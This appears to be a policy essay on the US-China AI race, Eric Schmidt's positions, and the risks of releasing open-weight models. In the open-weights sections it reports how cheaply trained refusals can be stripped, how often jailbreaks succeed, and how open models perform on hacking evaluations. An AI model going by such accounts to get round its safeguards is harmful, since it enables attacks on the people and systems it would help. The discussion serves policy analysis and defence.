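All this requires AI to speed up research as a whole, and coding is only part of research. If coding takes half of the time on a project and AI makes it eight times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed. Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, makes a version of this argument, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Experiments also need chips, and good ideas may get harder to find. But AI can matter before it automates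 all of research. METR (2026) criticised a risk report by Anthropic in May for overlooking substantial acceleration that could come before full automation.

The leader must also keep followers from copying its advances. They learn from published papers and leaked methods, and they can distil a leader's model as soon as it goes on sale. Alvin Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. He also doubts that a better model quickly becomes a military advantage. The Pentagon can take more than a year to certify a model for sensitive work, and it reportedly planned operations against Iran with a version of Claude that was 20 months old.

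Graylin compares the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone. In his version, America hunts the stag, which is superintelligence, while China collects hares, and America ends up with nothing. The analogy assumes that one country can't reach superintelligence alone, but people who want to reach AGI first think one can.

### What has happened since August 2025

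Schmidt and Xu wrote in their August op-ed that science had "yet to find a clear path" to intelligence that surpasses humans. Many researchers agreed. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), about three-quarters of 475 respondents thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

Two months after the op-ed, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at the time, and in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. The AAAI survey asked about AGI, and an agent that fails most freelance projects is not AGI, but anyone who took the survey as a reason to expect slow progress was badly wrong.

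There is now also direct evidence of the research loop. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic* estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, the pace of improvement has apparently doubled once, which the frontier camp could not claim in August 2025.

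So far the leaders' advantage has not visibly grown. By May 2026 Schmidt had cut his estimate of China's lag to under six months, according to IT之家's *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026). He added that the chip controls he had worked for were starting to fail. Graylin put the lag at two to three months. These estimates are fairly good evidence against a runaway lead up to the middle of 2026, but weaker evidence about the period since then. Comparisons of released models also leave out whatever the labs use internally.

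Capability has turned into output much more slowly. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Software ought to be the easiest case, since programmers took up AI early and can test its work immediately. If most of the gain in coding never reaches customers, hospitals will probably turn even less of AI's capability into output.

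In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They also see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

This supports Ding on economic growth, but it weakens the compounding argument less than it seems to. An AI lab is a single organisation full of eager users, so its research can speed up while hospitals and insurers are still deciding what to buy. Both camps could be right, with slow gains across the economy and fast ones inside a few companies. The most important question would then be whether those companies' lead can be turned into power before others catch up.

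### Chips, money and talent

The two aims compete most directly for chips, since a chip training a model can't be used to answer a doctor's questions at the same time. Sheehan used this constraint to infer China's intentions. He argued that a government set on a Manhattan Project for AGI would probably not tell officials across the country to use AI in healthcare and manufacturing, even if it had five million leading chips, which he thought was more than China had. American labs have far more chips, but they too have to divide them between research and customers.

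Adoption and the race to AGI conflict less over money. Christopher Symons, chief AI scientist at the health company Lirio, complained to Goldman that people who promote AGI "draw resources away from more concrete applications". Some of that surely happens inside companies. But most of the money is private, and investors who lost interest in AGI would be more likely to buy something else than to pay for AI training at a small manufacturer in Ohio. Adoption also supports frontier research, because customers' fees help pay for it.

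Building frontier models also supports adoption. Graylin notes that some Qwen models small enough to run on an iPhone perform at about the level of frontier models from a year earlier. He uses this to argue for diffusion, but someone had to build those frontier models first.

The race to AGI and wide adoption need partly different talent. Frontier labs compete for a fairly small number of researchers, while adoption needs many ordinary engineers, and managers willing to reorganise the work. Ding considers human capital the key to the marathon. He credits the Trump administration with recognising in its AI Action Plan that slow adoption is a bottleneck, but compares the plan to treating a sprained ankle while the patient is bleeding out, because he thinks the administration's other policies have done more harm.

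The aims do conflict in one choice Washington faces, whether to sell advanced chips to China. If AGI is close and the winner keeps its lead, delaying China by even a few months could be worth the lost sales. If the contest is about whose technology the world uses, refusing to sell gives Chinese chipmakers customers. Transformer describes the Biden administration as leaning towards the first view, and Trump's advisers David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan as holding the second. Schmidt and Xu's op-ed pointed towards the second, though Schmidt had done much to establish the first.

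### Schmidt on several sides

In a 2021 report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Schmidt, warned that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans". It asked for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Transformer traces much of the American story about a race with China to that report and the people around it, some of whom later worked in the Biden White House. The story had other sources too. American defence circles had been alarmed since China published its national AI plan in 2017, and technology companies found the idea of a race useful for resisting regulation.

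Few people seem to have replied to the August op-ed by name. The harshest criticism came from the podcast This Machine Kills, which accused Schmidt of arguing for practical uses, AGI and a power struggle with China all at once. The political scientist Henry Farrell was kinder. In Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, published the same day as the op-ed, he compared it with an essay on AGI that Schmidt had published in the Wall Street Journal a few months earlier. Schmidt had predicted there that AI would reach the level of the world's top scientists "likely by the end of the decade", and that "magic" would begin once systems could train themselves on their own data. Farrell thought it better to abandon a bad bet than to double down on it. He worried more about American strategy, in which policymakers had accepted the drawbacks of the chip controls partly because they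 believed self-improving AI was near.

Other critics were uneasy about the broader shift away from talking about AGI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Goldman that some companies were still explicitly trying to build systems smarter than any human, whatever people called them. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute accused Altman of playing down the term to avoid regulation. Neither was responding to Schmidt and Xu, but Adler's point applies to them because if the public stops hearing about AGI, it may also stop watching the people who build it.

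Schmidt's policies are easier to reconcile than his forecasts. Someone can want America to lead at the frontier and also think companies neglect the tools they already have. The op-ed objected to being "solely fixated" on AGI, which does not rule out pursuing it, and the December essay in TIME called for both pursuing AGI and wider adoption. Schmidt could also expect AGI soon and still fear an all-or-nothing race for it, as he did in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

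Schmidt's forecasts changed more. In April 2025 he expected AGI within three to five years, and in July Fortune reported that he considered superintelligence the "holy grail" of technology. By 19 August he was calling it "uncertain" how soon AGI could arrive. He may have changed his mind, since OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many people earlier that month. But if self-improving AI is three years away, benefits from adoption that take four decades to arrive would come too late, and the August op-ed should have explained why adoption was still the better priority. The evidence from 2026 supports his April forecast more than his August doubts.

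In July 2026, Schmidt and Xu published another New York Times op-ed, this time about public unrest and lost jobs. According to Chief Organizer's *A Tech Turncoat on AI Boom* (2026), they noted that China had stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles, and that its courts had ruled against dismissing workers just to replace them with AI. They now cited China as an example of restraint in adopting AI as well as enthusiasm for it. They asked the US government to treat AI as a public project, as NASA had done with space, to subsidise tools that serve the public, and to share some of the profits with citizens, perhaps through a sovereign wealth fund. In December, Schmidt had still left adoption to private companies. Chief Organizer agreed with the subsidies and profit-sharing but saw almost no chance of either happening.

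## Whether open release can be squared with safety limits

Nine months before Schmidt called in TIME for more American open models, he co-wrote a paper that proposed banning the publication of the most dangerous models. The positions are compatible as long as American companies publish models no more dangerous than those anyone can already download, but they conflict once Chinese companies publish models above the paper's limit, which may already have happened.

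### Schmidt's warnings about open weights

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that publishing the weights of a model that could help build weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing those weights. A government that stole such a model would still have to fear retaliation, but anyone could download a published one, including terrorists with nothing to lose. The paper therefore proposes banning the release of weights for models above a capability threshold, and gives expert-level skill in virology as an example. Hendrycks and his co-authors want to spread technology that mainly helps defenders, and to restrict technology that favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They reject a hands-off approach, but would rather hold developers liable for harm than require licences.

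Schmidt has since applied the worry to China. In a talk in Washington in May 2026, he said he liked America having a real competitor but disliked China's push for open-source AI, because it leaves the technology largely outside American control, or any control, according to a Chinese-language paraphrase by IT之家. In *China’s Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, Gardels quotes an undated remark by Schmidt to Noema magazine that he was "much more concerned about the proliferation of open source", but doesn't mention what Schmidt was comparing it with.

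The May complaint combines two objections. One is that nobody controls a published model, and more American open models make that worse because Washington can't recall them either. The other is that America has no say over Chinese models. Publishing American ones helps a little with that, because an American company can decide what to test and remove before release. The companies behind the July letter hosted by Microsoft also talk about control, but they mean control by a model's users.

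A capability threshold reconciles Schmidt's positions in principle. In TIME he asked for American open models but didn't ask companies to release their best ones, so they could publish everything below the virologist threshold and keep the rest closed. But the threshold stays fixed while competing models improve. Once a Chinese open model crosses it, American companies can only offer weaker open models. Those might still win plenty of users, since most offices don't need virologist-level capability, but America would have to give up on having the best open model in the world.

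A model that tests below the threshold on release day can also exceed it later, because outsiders can improve it. DeepSeek did this in January 2025, when it taught some of Meta's Llama models to reason by distilling R1 into them. A threshold therefore needs a safety margin, which makes the permitted models weaker still.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

A company that hosts its own model can watch for suspicious requests, filter them, ban the people who send them, fix safeguards that users have bypassed and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the company permanently loses these options once the weights are public, because copies run on private machines it can't see.

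Refusals trained into a model do remain when its weights are released, but AISI warns that people who have the weights can often undo this training easily. According to a November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, stripping the safeguards from one recent Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. This is a problem for Schmidt, who told Noema that developers should make open models safe through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes it towards the ones they prefer, and that nobody should be able to "back out" the result. This method is a standard way to teach refusals, which are among the least permanent safeguards.

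It also changes how to read tests of Chinese models' safeguards. In September 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, found that DeepSeek's model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt meant to get round safeguards), compared with 8% for American models. That is a poor result for DeepSeek's chatbot, but a criminal who has the weights doesn't need a jailbreak. CAISI, the AI testing centre within NIST, made the same point in July 2026 about GLM-5.2, which appeared to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models.

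Open release also has safety benefits. AISI's researchers need open weights for some of their studies of how models work, and a hospital that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send patient data to anyone else.

### How far open models trail in hacking

In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, which ranged from those a data analyst might manage to those requiring ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

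The gap was wider on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, thought this fitted the idea that open models are superficially strong but sometimes generalise less well. He may be right, though he co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models. AISI has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so it treats this result as weaker evidence than the short-task results.

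AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together a few days before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the same network attack on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. As TechInformed pointed out, the real gap is larger than the difference in steps, because the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge.

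On a benchmark of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses on the victim's machine. The best American models achieved it for an average of 20 flaws. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure what they could do. K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

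That gap has probably narrowed since. According to the House committees, an American AI company reported in September that the newest open model from Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Neither source is neutral, since the unnamed company competes with Zhipu and the committees want a tougher line on Chinese AI. But the committees add that NIST ranks Zhipu's model as the most cyber-capable open model yet. They conclude that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in areas like hacking. The lag in their own example is about five months, in line with AISI's estimate. A lag of that length is more alarming now because Mythos Preview was one of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured, and AISI had declined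 to predict whether open models would repeat it.

The next jump in offensive cyber capability has already happened. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* in December 2026. If open models stay as far behind closed ones as they are now, they will catch up with today's closed models by the middle of 2027.

All these tests measure hacking, while the threshold in *Superintelligence Strategy* is about viruses. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models already outperformed PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work and writing protocols, and that open models were four to eight months behind overall. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a similar gap for V4-Pro. Open models may therefore have already passed the virology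 threshold, at least on written tests. Helping a novice grow a dangerous virus in a real laboratory is much harder, and written tests don't measure it.

### What attackers have done so far

The NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Attackers combine hacking tools built for security testers with cheap open models, or with paid models they access through illegal resellers. So keeping weights secret doesn't stop every criminal from using a model. The NCSC did not publish how many attacks used open models and how many used paid ones.

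The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the agency thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. AI added speed, persistence and low cost. Open models stand out on price. In AISI's tests, a full run at the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro is less capable at hacking, but someone who attacks thousands of badly protected companies may prefer seventy V4-Pro runs to one Opus 4.5 run for about the same price.

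An attack in South Korea may have been an early case. Within a few days in late September and early October, an attacker breached several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House committees cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. Even if those reports are correct, the case doesn't show what the attacker would have managed with a different model.

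### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If people can remove a model's refusals, a developer could instead try not to teach it anything dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) proposes this, arguing that filtering the data a model first learns from gives open-weight models safeguards that resist tampering. Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, so an attacker only has to change the model's behaviour. If that material was filtered out, the attacker has to find it and train the model on it.

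Filtering the training data is the most promising way to reconcile Schmidt's two positions, because an American company could publish a model that leads the world at accounting and coding but lacks knowledge of pathogens. However, an attacker who already has the right documents can give them to the model, and a model that can search the web may find them by itself. The developer also has to filter before the main training run, so the method does nothing about models already on the internet.

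Filtering should work best in biology, where the most dangerous material is a small and fairly separate part of what a useful model needs. It is much less suited to hacking, where the evidence of misuse is, because fixing security flaws requires understanding how attackers use them. A model without that knowledge would be a worse programmer. Almost a year after *Deep Ignorance*, AISI still thought that no current approach guarantees safety, though it expected a combination of several to reduce the risk meaningfully.

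### The marginal-risk argument

Many opponents of limits accept that open models can do harm but ask how much danger a new one adds, which is called its marginal risk. They argue that a criminal who can't get an American model will download a Chinese one, so a limit on American developers loses them customers and protects nobody. Shao and Graylin (2026) make the economic part of this case in *Has the AI race shifted*. They expect a ban on open-weight models to hurt the United States more than China, since American companies would pay a premium for intelligence that everyone else gets cheaply.

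The argument holds for an American model that is about as capable as the best Chinese open one. If an American company had published a model as capable as Kimi K3 in August, hackers would have gained very little from it. But an equally capable model that costs a fortieth as much to run does add risk, because it makes many more attacks worthwhile.

The argument fails for a model more dangerous than any already public. In July the best American models could take over the target in about half of the Chrome tasks, and K3 could do it in none. If an American company had published the weights of one of those models, there would have been no Chinese substitute, so the marginal risk would have been close to the total risk. Opponents of limits can reply that China would catch up in five months anyway. The limit would then be a delay, and its value would depend on what defenders did in that time. Astral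 Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that a lag of about six months lets closed models serve as a warning and gives people time to prepare, and is neutral on open weights partly for that reason. This seems right for Chrome, since Google can fix a flaw for billions of users within weeks. The NCSC's evidence is less encouraging, because many of the victims had left old, well-known weaknesses unfixed.

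A rule based on marginal risk would let American companies match the best open model's dangerous abilities but not exceed them, so they could never lead in those abilities, though they could in others. If regulators instead let each release be slightly more dangerous than the best open model before it, the limit would keep rising. Ten releases that each used a 5% allowance would raise the danger of the best open model by 63%.

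Schmidt would have to choose between this marginal-risk rule and the fixed threshold in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The fixed threshold would make American companies stop at the virologist line even if Chinese models had crossed it, while the marginal-risk rule would let them follow. The marginal-risk rule fits his TIME essay better, and it loses little safety as long as the Chinese weights are available and equally good. But if Beijing's proposed export controls keep the most dangerous Chinese models from being published, American limits would protect people more, because attackers would have fewer substitutes.

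### Proposals for safer American models

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants America to publish open models and make them safer than Chinese ones. He proposes that the government promise to pay developers for open models that meet performance and safety criteria, and favour such models in its purchasing. He also asks the leading closed labs to consider selling American open-weight developers the right to train on their models' outputs. He thinks the government's payments would have to reach tens of billions of dollars. He must intend them to cover much more than training, because $10 billion would pay for 50 training runs at the roughly $200 million each that Kotasthane and colleagues cite.

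A safer American model doesn't stop criminals from picking a less safe Chinese one. Hedlin's case is stronger when it comes to Chinese developers. He suggests that America share its safety methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, and Chinese companies might well use a method that costs them little. He also argues that if America has no strong open models, China will see any American proposal to limit open models as a pretext for holding China back. He suggests that closed labs sell training rights, but he should have addressed the risk that an open model that learns from the best closed ones could pick up their dangerous abilities too.

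Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, from October 2026, proposes giving the labs the protection from antitrust law that they want so they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model passes an independent risk evaluation. This would cost taxpayers much less than Hedlin's plan. But the schedule is only predictable if the models usually pass, and a strict evaluator may fail the models that developers are waiting for. Labs would probably have to prepare a smaller or filtered version as a fallback.

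*Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes a tiered approach instead of a simple choice between open and closed. A proposal in Just Security calls for common testing standards for all models, open or closed, American or foreign. Its author thinks no Chinese model would come close to passing. But NIST can't make its standards binding, so a foreign ministry that prefers Qwen could ignore the result.

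### The closed labs and the MONITOR Act

OpenAI signed the companies' letter in favour of open weights, but Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, is far more hostile to them. According to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, he wrote on X that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". The post was personal and did not state company policy.

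Shao and Graylin write that Anthropic, which did not sign, used to complain about intellectual property theft but now gives safety as its main concern about open models. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to call for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. If such rules covered open-weight developers, the government could stop a dangerous model before there were any weights to publish.

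Anthropic and OpenAI would both profit from limits on free competitors. Shao and Graylin note that after OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, a DeepSeek model one point behind it on a widely used index still cost 60% less per task. They suspect that a ban's only purpose may be to suppress competition. But AISI sells no models and worries about the same irreversible risk, so the safety argument does not depend on trusting either company.

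Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The bill is not law. Wrongly approving an open model would be a permanent mistake, whereas a regulator could still order changes to a closed model or have it withdrawn. A sensible regulator would therefore test an open model with its safeguards removed and ask for a wider margin of safety. American developers would face delays that their Chinese competitors would not. Washington could at most keep unapproved Chinese models off American hosting services, and people in other countries could still run them on their own computers.

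Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang prefer liability to licensing, but liability works poorly for open weights. A bank in Seoul hacked with a Chinese open-weight model, for example, would have to prove which model the attacker used and then sue a company in China. The ban that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose on open release above a threshold would also require someone to test each model before release and decide whether it exceeds the threshold, which is much of what the MONITOR Act proposes.
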